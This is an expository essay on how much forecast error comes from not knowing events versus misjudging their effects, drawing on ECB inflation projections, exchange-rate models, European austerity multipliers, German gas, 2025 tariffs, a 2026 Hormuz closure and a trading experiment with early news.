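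### Rerunning a failed forecast with the right inputs

Nobody can score answers about hypothetical shocks, because the shocks never occur. Economists can compare forecasts of the real economy with what happened, and work out how much of the error came from not knowing about the shock in advance.

Most such forecasts come from a model that turns inputs, such as next year's oil price, into an output, such as inflation. Call the model g, the inputs that the forecasters assumed x̂, the inputs that actually occurred x, and the actual outcome z. Then the error is

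z − g(x̂) = [g(x) − g(x̂)] + [z − g(x)]

The input error, g(x) − g(x̂), is how much the forecast changes when the real inputs replace the assumed ones. The remainder, z − g(x), is the error the model would have made even with perfect inputs. If a good event forecaster were all that economists lacked, the remainder would be small.

The European Central Bank (ECB) had reason to do this calculation. In December 2021, two months before Russia invaded Ukraine, staff at the ECB and the national central banks published their inflation projections for the euro area. By the end of 2022, inflation was about 8 percentage points higher than they had projected. Their projection for economic growth was off by almost 1 percentage point.

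In *The 2021-24 inflation surge through the lens of the ECB-BASE model*, Angelini, Darracq Pariès and Zimic (2025) reran one of the ECB's main models starting from December 2021, using the actual paths of energy prices, food prices, interest rates, government budgets, exchange rates and foreign demand. They found that unexpected energy and food prices explained about 70% of the inflation forecast error in the last quarter of 2022.

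Seventy percent of an 8-point error is 5.6 points, which leaves about 2.4. This is a strong result in favour of event forecasting, because economists who had known what would happen to energy and food prices would have avoided most of the error with an ordinary model. An error of 2.4 points is still large for a central bank that aims for 2% inflation, but a bank that had foreseen the other 5.6 would have known it was facing a crisis.

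Event forecasting deserves full credit for the 5.6 points only if the forecaster could have predicted consumer energy and food prices as well as the invasion. The rerun used the prices that consumers actually paid, which are part of the inflation index the model was predicting. Someone who had foreseen only the invasion would still have had to work out how it would affect the wholesale price of gas, and how that would affect household bills. Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2023), in *An updated assessment of short-term inflation projections by Eurosystem and ECB staff*, explain that the second step was hard because regulation, government relief and the terms of customers' contracts all affected how much of the increase reached consumers, and how soon.

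### What is in the other 2.4 points

Only part of the remainder comes from a wrong idea of how the economy reacts to the shock. A small part of the 2.4 points comes from the other inputs, such as budgets and demand from abroad. Some may also come from surprises that nobody fed into the model, and some from errors in the data.

Angelini and colleagues found that the model had underestimated core inflation, which excludes energy and food. When they strengthened the link from energy prices to other prices, the average error in core inflation fell by about 60%. The model would also have predicted falling wages and employment, because expensive energy was making the euro area poorer, but both rose fairly strongly. The forecasts improved substantially when the economists made wages respond more to past inflation and let firms keep workers they didn't immediately need.

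They chose these changes after seeing what had happened, and a model with enough adjustable parts can fit almost any past. So the exercise shows that mistaken effects could explain much of the remainder, but it doesn't prove that they did. Angelini and colleagues write that the link between energy and other prices may have changed because the shock was so large, in which case earlier data could not have revealed the change.

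Another difficulty is that the model g appears in both parts of the formula. Suppose, with invented numbers, that energy prices rise by 40% more than anyone assumed, and that each extra 1% adds 0.2 points to inflation. The total error is then 8 points. If an economist's model has an effect of 0.14 points instead, correcting the energy price raises its forecast by 5.6 points and leaves an error of 2.4. With an effect of 0.1, the correction removes 4 points and leaves 4, and with the true effect it removes all 8. The more a model underestimates the effect, the less a perfect forecast of energy prices seems to be worth. The 70% figure therefore depends on this particular model as well as on the events of 2022.

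The share of forecast error that comes from wrong assumptions also depends on when the forecast was made. In *What explains recent errors in the inflation projections*, Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2022) attributed about three quarters of the ECB's errors during 2021 and the first quarter of 2022 to wrong assumptions, mainly about energy. In their 2023 update, which covers projections made one quarter ahead, the share that wrong assumptions could not explain rose to 50% in the third quarter of 2022 and almost 100% in the fourth. Angelini and colleagues attributed 70% of the error in that fourth quarter to energy and food.

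The two results are compatible because forecasters in December 2021 didn't know that there would be a war. By September 2022 they knew about the war and the gas prices, so they had much less left to learn about the inputs. They still didn't know how quickly the shock would spread to other prices, or about smaller surprises such as an unexpectedly strong labour market. The error had also become much smaller, and was back within its normal pre-pandemic range. Chahad, Martínez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *An update on the accuracy of recent Eurosystem/ECB staff projections*, report that errors then stayed close to their pre-pandemic level. They attribute a significant share of these errors to energy prices, which in 2023 were lower than markets had expected, and think that most of the rest came from shocks spreading in unusual ways.

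A minister with a perfect forecaster is in a similar position to the ECB's staff in September 2022. Both already know about the main shock, and most of their remaining mistakes are about its consequences. These mistakes may be small compared with the one the forecaster prevented, but they are the ones that matter when choosing a response.

Angelini and colleagues used the model to estimate what would have happened if the ECB had kept interest rates where it expected them to be in December 2021, instead of raising them sharply. If people had gone on trusting the bank to bring inflation back to its target, inflation would have been about 0.7 points higher at the end of 2024. If they had started to expect inflation to continue, as Americans did in the 1970s, it would have been about 2 points higher. Even if the bank had known every future energy price, it wouldn't have known which way people's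 expectations would go.

### Exchange rates and the no-change forecast

Energy explains much of the ECB's error partly because economists broadly understand how energy prices affect inflation. In other areas, they may know a lot about the inputs but very little about their effects. The most famous example is exchange rates, the subject of *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983).

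In the 1970s the major currencies had begun to float freely, and economists had built models to explain their movements. Meese and Rogoff tested three of the best known, all of which are versions of a single equation:

s = a₀ + a₁(m − m\*) + a₂(y − y\*) + a₃(r − r\*) + a₄(π − π\*) + a₅TB + a₆TB\* + u

Here s is the logarithm of the price of a foreign currency in dollars. The letters m and y are the logarithms of the money supply and national income, r is the short-term interest rate, π is expected inflation, and TB is the accumulated trade balance. Letters without an asterisk refer to the United States and letters with one to the other country. The last term, u, covers everything else.

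These models fitted past data reasonably well. Meese and Rogoff wanted to know if the models could also explain months that weren't used to build them. They fitted each model to data from March 1973 to November 1976 and forecast the dollar's value against the pound, the mark, the yen and a basket of currencies, up to twelve months ahead. Then they added another month of data, refitted the models and made new forecasts, repeating this until the middle of 1981.

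A forecaster at the time would have had to guess next year's money supply and interest rates. Meese and Rogoff gave the models an advantage by supplying the actual figures. They compared the results with a "random walk" forecast, which assumes that the exchange rate will stay where it is today. None of the models did better, even though the random walk forecast used no information about the economy.

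Nearly all of the inputs were published statistics of the kind that forecasting sites ask about every month. A perfect event forecaster could have supplied them a year early. But anyone who used them in these models to predict the dollar would have done no better than by assuming its value would stay the same.

Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, tested whether the models had failed only because there was too little data to estimate the effects. Instead of estimating most of the coefficients, they tried a wide range of values taken from economic theory and earlier research. The models still performed poorly at horizons of up to a year.

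Rogoff (2008), in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"*, describes the limits of this result. He and Meese showed only that the no-change forecast was no worse than the models. At horizons of more than two years, the models seemed to do better. Later research found that they also get the immediate reaction to news about interest rates roughly right, and that the currencies of commodity exporters such as Australia and Canada follow world commodity prices fairly closely. But Rogoff judged that the glass was at best "10 percent full". The original finding had held up for 25 years at horizons between one month and one year, which he considers the most important range for policy.

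As with the ECB's 2.4 points, the failure has more than one possible cause. The models may have had the effects wrong, or the effects may have kept changing. The effects may also have been right but small compared with things the models left out, such as sudden changes in how much risk investors were willing to take, in which case the forecaster had forecast the wrong events.

The article on which Rogoff was commenting makes a more basic objection. Engel, Mark and West, in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*, argue that testing models with realised inputs can be arbitrary, because one can improve or worsen the results by rewriting the model. Rogoff explains this with a simple case. Suppose the exchange rate is s = x + u, where x is an input and u is the error. Exactly the same model can be written as

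s = ⅔s + ⅓(x + u)

If a researcher now uses the actual values of both s and x as inputs on the right-hand side, the error is only a third as large. The error shrinks because the researcher has supplied two thirds of the answer, not because the model has improved.

Rogoff replies that most exchange-rate studies easily avoid this trap. The warning is still useful for the ECB's calculation, whose inputs included the actual consumer prices of energy and food. Before drawing conclusions from a claim that a model does well with the right inputs, one has to check how much of the outcome those inputs already contained.

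### How the models got better

The models do better in more recent evidence. *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think* (Engel and Wu, 2024) uses a similar equation, adding mainly measures of financial stress and of the demand for safe, easily sold assets. Between 1999 and 2023, the equation explains between 24% and 38% of the monthly changes in the dollar's value against seven currencies, including the euro and the pound. This is a very good result for monthly changes, which the older models failed to explain.

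Engel and Wu also repeated the original type of test, again using the actual inputs. For each month from March 1993, they estimated the effects from the previous 20 years of data and predicted the change in the exchange rate. In the early years the model clearly beat the no-change forecast only for the Canadian dollar, but by 2023 it had done so for all seven currencies. Their statistical test allows for the fact that the model has to estimate its coefficients while the no-change forecast doesn't. Rogoff pointed out in 2008 that a model can sometimes pass this test even though its raw errors are larger than those of the no-change forecast, so passing doesn't always mean that a trader would have done better with the model.

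The yen and the Swiss franc remain exceptions. The same equation explains only about a tenth of their monthly movements, and some of the estimated effects have the wrong sign. Engel and Wu think this is because Japan and Switzerland have had long periods of falling prices and have intervened heavily in currency markets, and because investors buy their currencies in a crisis, as they do the dollar.

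The claim that economists can't explain exchange rates even when they know the inputs was true of the 1970s but is no longer true for most major currencies, so it would be wrong to rest the premise about judgment on the 1983 result alone. But even when given every input, the new model leaves more than 60% of the monthly movements unexplained, so a company that trades abroad would still face most of its currency risk if it knew these statistics perfectly.

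Engel and Wu tentatively attribute the improvement more to changes in the world than to changes in the economics. In the 1970s central banks didn't reliably raise interest rates enough to control inflation, so investors had little basis for predicting what they would do next, and exchange rates could drift on self-fulfilling expectations. Once central banks committed to inflation targets, news about inflation and interest rates began to move currencies as the models predicted. This explanation matters more for the minister than the percentages do, because if it is right, the effect of an event depends on how people expect the authorities to respond, and an estimate that was useless in 1980 and good in 2010 could become useless again under a different policy.

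## Forecasts of what announced policies and supply cuts would do

Economists sometimes forecast the effects of an event that people expect or fear. Governments announce budget cuts before making them, and a hostile supplier can threaten to cut off gas supplies. If the event happens, anyone can compare the published forecasts with the outcome.

These forecasts can be wrong about an effect's direction, size or timing, and some errors do more harm than others. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if an event would cost the country more than $3 billion, and the true cost is $10 billion. An adviser who expects a gain has the direction wrong and will advise against the precaution. One who expects a loss of $5 billion underestimates it by half but still gives the right advice, while one who expects a loss of $2 billion doesn't. Timing matters when the precaution is temporary, since it may end before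 the loss occurs.

### Budget cuts in Europe

By early 2010 the financial crisis had left many European governments with large deficits, and they announced several years of spending cuts and tax rises. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) knew of these plans when they published their growth forecasts that April. To account for the plans, they had to assume a value for the fiscal multiplier, which is how much GDP falls for each euro of cuts or tax rises. Forecasters rarely state a single multiplier, but their forecasts imply one.

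Two economists at the IMF, Blanchard and Leigh (2013), in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, tested whether that multiplier had been too low. They fitted a line through data from 26 European economies:

growth forecast error = α + β × planned cuts + ε

The forecast error is a country's actual growth over 2010 and 2011 minus the growth the IMF had forecast. Planned cuts, which include tax rises, are measured as a percentage of GDP, and ε covers everything else. The forecasters already knew the plans, so if they used the right multiplier, their errors should be unrelated to the size of the planned cuts, and β should be zero. If their multiplier was too low, growth should have fallen furthest short of the forecasts in the countries that planned the biggest cuts, and β should be negative.

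The coefficient was −1.095, meaning that for every extra 1% of GDP in planned cuts, GDP ended up about 1% lower than forecast. The plans alone accounted for half of the variation in the forecast errors. Without Germany and Greece, which had the largest policy changes, the coefficient was −0.776. Blanchard and Leigh think forecasters had assumed a multiplier of about 0.5, which would put the true multiplier well above 1. They suggest that cuts did unusual damage because interest rates were already close to zero, so central banks couldn't reduce the harm by lowering them, and because many households and firms couldn't borrow to keep up their spending.

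One objection is that governments don't always do what they plan. Gros, Liscai and Shamsfakhr (2022), in *Planned Fiscal Consolidation and Under-Estimated Multipliers*, split the forecast error into parts. If μ is the true multiplier and μ̂ the assumed one, then

growth forecast error = (μ̂ − μ) × planned cuts − μ × (actual cuts − planned cuts) + other surprises

The first term is a mistake about the effect of cuts, and the second is a mistake about the event, because the government cut more or less than the forecasters expected. Blanchard and Leigh's equation leaves out the second term, which can distort β if countries with ambitious plans are also the ones that fail to carry them out. Gros and colleagues found that in the euro area, the plans in the IMF's 2009 forecasts had almost no relation to what governments then did. But Blanchard and Leigh had checked this for the 2010 forecasts and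 found that each extra point of planned cuts was associated with 1.06 points of actual cuts. The objection is therefore much weaker for their main result than for the year before. Using the European Commission's forecasts, Gros and colleagues found that forecasters had underestimated the multiplier mainly in 2011, and that its true value never exceeded 1.

In *OECD Forecasts During and After the Financial Crisis*, economists at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, found little evidence that underestimating the effect of cuts had contributed much to the OECD's own forecast errors in the recovery. A more important reason was that its forecasters had repeatedly assumed the euro crisis would ease, an assumption that a perfect forecaster of events could have corrected. This may be compatible with Blanchard and Leigh's finding, because they also found a weaker relationship in the OECD's forecasts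 than in the IMF's, and they note that the OECD may have been using a multiplier closer to 1.

In *What did forecasters learn during the European sovereign debt crisis*, Górnicka, Kamps and colleagues (2018) calculated the multipliers that forecasters had assumed instead of guessing them. They compared two forecasts that the European Commission published for countries with excessive deficits, one without further cuts and one with the cuts it recommended. The assumed multiplier averaged about a quarter in 2009–11 and was close to zero in the first half of 2010, when some economists expected cuts to increase growth by restoring confidence. By 2012–15 it had risen to about two thirds. Górnicka and colleagues agree with Blanchard and Leigh that the early forecasts were too optimistic, but they conclude that the true multiplier was still below 1 because the forecasters had started from such a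 low number.

Even that smaller error could matter a great deal to a finance minister. Greece's public debt was 129% of GDP at the end of 2009. Suppose that each euro of lost GDP costs the government 40 cents in lower taxes and higher benefits. With a multiplier of m, cutting 1% of GDP changes the debt ratio in the first year by roughly

−(1 − 0.4m) + 1.29m = 1.69m − 1

percentage points. The first term is the money saved, and the second is the effect of dividing the debt by a smaller GDP. With a multiplier of 0.25 the ratio falls by about 0.6 points, but with a multiplier of 0.9 it rises by about 0.5. An error about the size of the effect on GDP has become an error about the direction of the effect on debt, at least at first. The cuts go on saving money in later years, so the ratio may still fall eventually.

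Greece's economy did much worse than forecast. According to the IMF's *Greece* (2013), an evaluation of its own lending programme, GDP fell 17% from 2009 to 2012 rather than the projected 5.5%, and unemployment reached 25% rather than 15%. The multiplier can't explain all of this, since the banks also lost 30% of their deposits and many of the planned reforms stalled.

A better forecast might not have slowed the cuts. The IMF's evaluators thought that rapid cuts were unavoidable because Greece could no longer borrow from markets and other governments limited how much they would lend. But a better forecast could well have changed the decision about Greece's existing debt. The IMF requires its central forecast to show that a borrower's debt is sustainable, and in 2010 it projected that Greece's debt would fall to 120% of GDP by 2020. With the weaker growth and inflation known by early 2013,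 the same calculation gives about 180%. Private creditors took large losses in March 2012, almost two years into the programme, and an accurate growth forecast would have made it hard to wait that long.

### Russian gas in Germany

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany was getting about 55% of its gas from Russia. Less than two weeks later, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022), in *What if?*, estimated that if the gas stopped, whether because Germany banned it or Russia cut it off, German GDP would be between 0.5% and 3% lower than otherwise. That would have been a recession within the range of those Germany had been through before.

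Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that didn't really work. Industry leaders warned of economic ruin. Three economists on the optimistic side, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), later reviewed the debate in *The Power of Substitution*. They list studies paid for by trade unions and business associations that predicted losses of 6% to 12%. The economist Tom Krebs and the consultancy Prognos both gave the highest figure. Michael Hüther, the head of an industry-financed research institute, warned of 2.5 to 3 million more people out of work.

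Most of the disagreement was about how easily the economy could replace gas with other things. A simple version of the optimists' model makes the point. If gas is a share α of the economy's inputs and its supply falls to a fraction g of normal, output falls to

[α g^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)]^(σ/(σ−1))

of its normal level. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily users can replace gas. In Germany α was about 1%. If replacing gas is impossible (σ = 0), losing 20% of it means losing 20% of output, however small its share. But if σ is just 0.05, the loss is only 2.7%. An adviser who rounds "very hard to replace" down to "impossible" therefore overestimates the damage more than sevenfold.

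Moll and colleagues argue that replacing gas is easier for a whole economy than for any one factory. Factory managers may have been right about their own plants, since nobody can convert a glass furnace from gas to oil overnight. But a company that fills bottles can import them, and the furnace's owner can convert it by the following winter.

Russia reduced its deliveries in June 2022 and stopped sending gas through its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. Between July and March, Germany used about 20% less gas than in earlier years, with industry cutting its use by 26% and households by 17%. Extra imports from Norway and elsewhere replaced much of the Russian supply. Output of energy-intensive products such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20%, but total industrial production fell only slightly. Germany's GDP grew by almost 2% in 2022 but shrank by 0.4% and 0.1% in the two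 winter quarters.

Krebs (2023), in *The Energy Crisis in Germany*, replied that growth figures alone can't measure the effect of the crisis. He used forecasts from before the invasion to estimate GDP without it, and put the loss at 4.3% after one year, more than Bachmann and colleagues had predicted. Real wages were 3.4% lower than forecast. His estimate covers everything that followed from the war, including higher interest rates and general uncertainty, so the loss of gas alone presumably reduced GDP by less. Even so, a loss of 12% isn't credible because, as Moll and colleagues point out, GDP barely grew in this period, so it would have had to grow by about 12% without the cut-off.

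Krebs offers a better defence of the pessimists. He argues that their largest estimates were for a gas shortage that never happened. Germany's main economic institutes and its central bank had also estimated that a severe shortage would cause a loss of between 8% and more than 10%. He thinks Germany avoided the shortage through a mixture of government decisions and luck.

The weather may have been a piece of luck, because people use more gas in cold winters. Moll and colleagues cite an estimate by Ruhnau and co-authors that Germans used 23% less gas in the second half of 2022 than expected from the temperature alone, so mild weather doesn't explain the savings up to December. Moll and colleagues also calculated the effect of the gas stopping in April instead. Germany imported about 100 terawatt-hours of Russian gas between April and August, and had 160 left in storage at the end of the winter.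 Without those imports it would still have had 60, or about a quarter of its storage capacity. This assumes the same consumption and therefore the same weather. Those 60 terawatt-hours are about 6% of the gas Germany uses in a normal year, so a much colder winter could have made an April cut-off dangerous. But higher prices from April would also have given people more reason to save gas.

The chancellor had to choose between these forecasts in March, before any of this had happened. He could have checked them in one way. Bachmann and colleagues used an approximation in which the loss depends on how much of national spending goes on imported gas:

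loss ≈ [s + ½Δs] × fall in gas imports

Here s is that share before the cut-off, Δs is its increase, and the fall in imports is in logarithms. They assumed that the share would rise from 1.2% to 4.8%, so a 30% fall in gas imports would cause a loss of about 1%. For the same fall to cause a loss of 12%, the share would have to reach about two thirds, with Germans spending most of their money on gas. The share actually peaked at about 4%. The approximation leaves out the jobs lost when people who pay more for energy spend less on other things. Moll and colleagues now consider this the biggest gap in their analysis, but it is unlikely to raise the loss from 1% to 12%.

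The size of the predicted loss was crucial to the government's decision to keep importing. Moll and colleagues call the delay in sanctions "a major missed opportunity" to stand up to Putin. That judgment also depends on how badly an embargo would have hurt Russia, which a forecast of German GDP does not measure.

A perfect event forecaster could have helped Scholz greatly in March by telling him that Russian gas would stop by September even if Germany went on buying it, so an embargo would bring the loss forward by only five months. But he would still have needed to know how bad the loss would be. If he believed the 12% figure, the natural response was to buy and store as much Russian gas as possible while it lasted. If he believed the estimate of 0.5% to 3%, he could have considered banning it at once.

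### American tariffs in 2025

The tariffs that President Trump imposed in 2025 are a harder case, because nobody knew in advance what they would be. The Wall Street Journal surveyed economists in January, when he had promised tariffs but not yet announced most of them. The economists expected inflation of nearly 3% in 2025, up from the forecast of about 2% they had made before his election. They also predicted growth of 2%, slightly higher unemployment and no recession. In April he announced high tariffs on most of America's trading partners. Many people feared a slump, but very few economists ever made a recession their main forecast, according to a commentary in Newsday.

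There was no slump. According to Econbrowser's *Why didn’t Trump’s tariffs crash the economy in 2025?*, inflation in the year to November was 2.7%, the same as at the end of 2024. Unemployment had risen from 4.1% to 4.6%, and growth in the third quarter was strong. The article concludes that the damage so far looked smaller than predicted. In *The Economists Got 2025 All Wrong*, the commentator Stephen Moore claimed that economists had predicted high inflation and low growth because they hated Trump. But Economist Writing Every Day's *How Good Were 2025 Forecasts?* found that the January survey's inflation forecast was exactly right.

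Economists could forecast inflation correctly and still be wrong about tariffs, though, because they had to guess both the tariffs and their effect, and two mistakes can cancel out. A week after his April announcement, Trump suspended most of the higher rates for 90 days, and in May he reduced those on China. An economist who predicted severe damage from the April tariffs may have been right about their effect but wrong about how long they would last. Gros and colleagues drew the same distinction between planned and actual budget cuts. A perfect forecaster of events would have avoided the error about how long the tariffs would last.

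Other things, including the AI boom, were holding up the economy. The St. Louis Fed estimated that the boom accounted for about 40% of American growth in the first eight months of 2025, according to Brookings, a Washington research institute. Without the tariffs, growth might have been higher and inflation might have fallen.

The Econbrowser article attributes the forecasters' error mainly to timing and predicts that more of the effects will show up later. Even a timing error could lead a central bank to make a harmful decision. If it keeps interest rates high in 2025 to fight inflation that doesn't arrive until 2026, it slows the economy in the wrong year. But it is hard to tell from inflation in 2026 whether the effects were only late, because a war also pushed up the price of oil at the end of February.

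### The strait that did close

The energy minister's problem became real on 28 February 2026, when war with Iran began. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, soon almost stopped. The World Bank called the closure the largest oil market disruption in history. By the end of March, the price of Brent crude, the international benchmark, had risen by about 65%.

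Forecasters raised their estimates quickly. In a Reuters poll reported by Channel Africa, economists and analysts had expected Brent to average $63.85 a barrel in 2026. A month into the war they expected $82.85, and in April $86.38 (EnergyNow, 2026). Others warned of far higher prices if the closure lasted. An analyst quoted in World Oil's *Extended Hormuz closure could push oil toward $110, analyst warns* (2026) was right about that risk, as Brent passed $120 in April. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie's worst case was nearly $200 by the end of the year, according to JPT's *Prolonged Strait of Hormuz Crisis May Send Oil Near $200/bbl by Year-End*.

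Goldman Sachs's forecasts were the most useful for judging effects because the bank gave separate predictions for different events. Fortune (2026) reported them on 9 April. If oil began to flow again that weekend, Goldman expected Brent to average $82 in the third quarter. If the flow resumed a month later, it expected an average above $100 in the second half of the year. If the closure lasted longer and the region lost some production, it expected $120 in the third quarter.

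The strait did not reopen that weekend, and in mid-June, after more than 100 days, it was still severely restricted. Yet in August the US Energy Information Administration expected Brent to average $85 in the third quarter, according to RiEnergia's *What 2026 taught us about oil prices*. Goldman's main forecast was therefore nearly right about the price, even though it was wrong about the event. A minister with a perfect forecast of the closure would have rejected Goldman's price forecast and planned for oil at more than $100, perhaps by rationing fuel unnecessarily. The minister's price forecast would have been less accurate because the estimate of the closure's effect on prices was too high.

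Energy analysts don't agree on why. Axios' *How the Iran war energy crisis defied expectations* (2026) reports that China, the largest importer, bought only 7 to 8 million barrels a day in May, compared with 11 to 12 million in 2025. Refineries were also more flexible than analysts had thought, and in some places drivers and businesses cut back more when prices rose. RiEnergia reports that by late summer suppliers had rerouted or replaced about two thirds of the oil that normally goes through the strait.

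Even with a correct forecast of the crude price, the minister wouldn't have known what drivers would pay. With about a tenth of the world's refining capacity out of action, European petrol and diesel prices rose slightly in a month when Brent fell by 16%.

### How typical the misses are

Economists and journalists write more about large misses than about forecasts that came true, so we can't tell from four famous cases how often forecasts of effects go wrong. Even in these cases, Bachmann and colleagues were roughly right about Germany, and the IMF correctly projected how far Greece's trade and payments deficit would shrink. In all four, most forecasters also predicted the direction of the effect correctly; the exceptions were those who expected budget cuts to help growth.

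Blanchard and Leigh's method is less open to this bias because it covers every country with the necessary data, whether or not its forecast was memorable. When they applied it to the years from 1997 to 2008, β was −0.08, too close to zero to be evidence of any error. For 14 emerging economies in 2010–11, it was 0.007. A β of zero means that forecasters weren't consistently overestimating or underestimating the effect of budget plans, though individual forecasts could still be wrong. Economists seem to have had the average multiplier about right in ordinary conditions. They went wrong when interest rates were near zero and banks were in trouble, which most of them had never experienced.

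Germany had never lost its Russian gas before, and the Strait of Hormuz had never been closed for so long. Ministers most need advice about rare events like these. They can't correct that advice by assuming that experts always exaggerate the harm. That assumption would have improved the forecasts about Russian gas and the price of oil, but in 2010 it would have worsened forecasts of the effects of budget cuts, which were already too optimistic.

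## Traders who were given tomorrow's news

Traders bet on how news will affect prices, and they often find out within a day whether they were right. The writer and former trader Nassim Taleb has suggested that an investor who got the news 24 hours early would go bust in less than a year. Elm Wealth's *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) reports an experiment that the investment firm ran in November 2023 to test this idea.

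### Fifteen front pages

The players were 118 young adults with financial training, most of them in graduate finance or business programmes at selective American universities. Each got $50 to trade with and could keep the final balance, up to $100. They saw 15 front pages of the Wall Street Journal, one from each year from 2008 to 2022, on which Elm Wealth had blacked out the market prices. A player shown a Wednesday paper could trade at Monday's closing prices, and the trade closed at Tuesday's. The player therefore knew Tuesday's main events before Tuesday's trading began.

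Elm Wealth picked the days from the more volatile half of trading days. A third had official jobs reports and another third had Federal Reserve announcements. On each day, players could bet on a rise or a fall in American shares (the S&P 500 index), in 30-year government bonds or in both, or skip the day. They could also use leverage to take positions of up to 50 times their own money in each market. At 50 times, a 1% move in the right direction earns 50%, and a 2% move in the wrong direction loses everything.

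The average gain was 3.2%, statistically indistinguishable from breaking even. About 45% of the players lost money and 16% went bust, while 20% reached the $100 maximum. They got the direction right in 51.5% of their 2,067 trades, barely better than chance. All those trades were bets on the same 30 market moves, so the 51.5% is less precise than it would be if the trades were independent.

Elm Wealth also put the game online, where six people played it repeatedly until they knew how both markets had moved on every day. They then bet the maximum each time and increased their starting money 70,575-fold. They played the same days under the same rules as the other online players, but they knew the price changes as well as the news.

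A front page is far from a perfect forecast of events. It leaves out most of what happened, and several players complained that they didn't know what investors had been worried about at the time. But it also gave them hints about how markets reacted, which an event forecaster wouldn't, because journalists write after seeing the reaction. Elm Wealth notes that journalists may call an ambiguous jobs report "weak" because bond prices rose after it.

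### Misreading the news and betting too much

The players misread the news and bet too much on their readings. Elm Wealth later calculated how they would have done with the same trades but steady, moderate leverage (6 times for shares and 8 times for bonds). It also tested simple rules, such as betting against bonds when most of the news pointed to a stronger economy, higher inflation or a stricter Federal Reserve, and staying out when the news was mixed. Finally, it invited five veteran traders to play, including the head of trading at a large American bank and the founder of a large hedge fund.

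| Who traded | Shares: direction right | Bonds: direction right | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 118 players | 48% | 56% | 3% |
| The same trades with steady leverage | 48% | 56% | 10% |
| Simple rules | 58% | 64% | 140% |
| Five veterans | 56% | 71% | 130% |

With steady leverage, none of the players would have gone bust, and only 4% would have lost more than half their money, compared with 28% in the actual game. But the average gain would still have been small. The simple rules did far better because they were right more often. Elm Wealth credits the veterans' success mostly to how they sized their bets. But judging by the table, moderate sizing mainly prevents ruin, and most of the profit comes from reading the news correctly.

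Interpreting the news and sizing bets are hard to separate completely, because good sizing depends on knowing which interpretations to trust. The veterans got 63% of their trades right, skipped about a third of the opportunities and bet heavily on a few. All five made money, with a median gain of 60%. On eight of the 30 market moves, the younger players were right about twice as often as they were wrong, but they didn't bet more on those moves.

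These comparisons are suggestive at best. Elm Wealth hand-picked the five veterans, who played unsupervised and made only about 100 trades between them. It tested the simple rules on no more than 15 days per market, already knowing how the markets had moved. The $100 limit held down the younger players' average, and people may take more risk with a free $50 than with their savings. The researchers manage money and had recently written a book about investment sizing, so they had an interest in finding that sizing matters.

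### How a trader who is usually right goes broke

The danger of betting too much doesn't depend on the experiment, because simple arithmetic shows it. Suppose a trader is right 55% of the time, and shares rise or fall by exactly 1.75% a day, roughly the typical move that Elm Wealth assumes for days like these. With leverage L, each trade wins or loses a fraction f = 0.0175 × L of the trader's wealth. After n wins and m losses, a starting sum W₀ has become

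W = W₀ (1 + f)ⁿ (1 − f)ᵐ

In 20 trades, the typical result is 11 wins and 9 losses. The table shows what happens to $1,000.

| Leverage | Won or lost per trade | Average wealth after 20 trades | Typical wealth after 20 trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 10.5% | $1,232 | $1,105 |
| 20 times | 35% | $1,990 | $562 |
| 50 times | 87.5% | $5,353 | Less than 1 cent |

The average keeps growing with leverage because a few lucky traders become very rich. The typical trader is ruined, since a loss of 87.5% leaves an eighth of the money and a win less than doubles it.

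The Kelly criterion is a standard formula for the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For a bet that wins or loses the same amount, the stake is a fraction 2p − 1 of the trader's wealth, where p is the chance of being right. Here that is 10%, or leverage of about 6 times. Above about 11 times, typical wealth shrinks even though every bet is favourable. The players in the experiment used an average of 13 times on shares, where they were right less than half the time. Real markets are also riskier than this example, because at 20 times leverage a single 5% move the wrong way wipes out the account.

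AI systems have made the same mistake. In 2026 Elm Wealth had four language models (Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok) play ten rounds of the game. Claude finished with the most money on average, followed by ChatGPT, and Grok roughly broke even, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Elm Wealth had told the models to play as a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor whose entire financial wealth was at stake. *Do AIs Make Good Traders?* (Elm Wealth, 2026) concludes that they "took way too much risk" for such an investor.

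The models' profits are weak evidence that they can interpret news, because they may have learned from their training data how markets moved on those days. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a paper on language models and share prices, describes a planned test that uses only news published after the models' release to avoid this problem.

### News and surprise

Reading the market's reaction is hard partly because prices already reflect what traders expect. Let x be what happens and e what the market expected. The price then changes by roughly

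k(x − e)

where k is how strongly this kind of news affects the price. The difference x − e is the surprise. A perfect event forecaster supplies x, but a trader also needs e and k.

Suppose a barrel of oil would cost $80 with the strait open and $120 with it closed. If traders put the chance of a closure at 10%, oil sells for about $84 today, and a closure will raise the price by $36. If they put it at 80%, oil already sells for about $112, and a closure will raise the price by only $8. In both cases, the forecaster tells the trader only that the strait will close.

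The energy minister has an easier task in this respect. Drivers have to pay for $120 oil whether or not anyone expected it, so the minister needs to know the full effect of the $40 rise and doesn't need to work out how much of it was a surprise. The same people would therefore advise a minister somewhat better than their failures as traders suggest.

Even the sign of k can be unclear. A strong jobs report can raise share prices by suggesting higher company profits, or lower them by making the Federal Reserve more likely to raise interest rates. A stronger economy and higher interest rates both push bond prices down, which may be why the younger players and the veterans both did better with bonds. Matching prices to news is difficult even afterwards. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* cites Roll's 1988 finding that market, industry and public news explained only a small part of the returns on individual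 shares.

### Buying announcements before their release

Company earnings are a better test of what advance news is worth, because analysts publish forecasts that traders can look up. Between 2010 and 2015, hackers broke into the three largest newswires, which distribute companies' press releases, and stole earnings announcements hours before publication. They sold the announcements to traders. *Price Revelation from Insider Trading* (Akey, Grégoire and Martineau, 2019) reports that these traders made more than $100 million.

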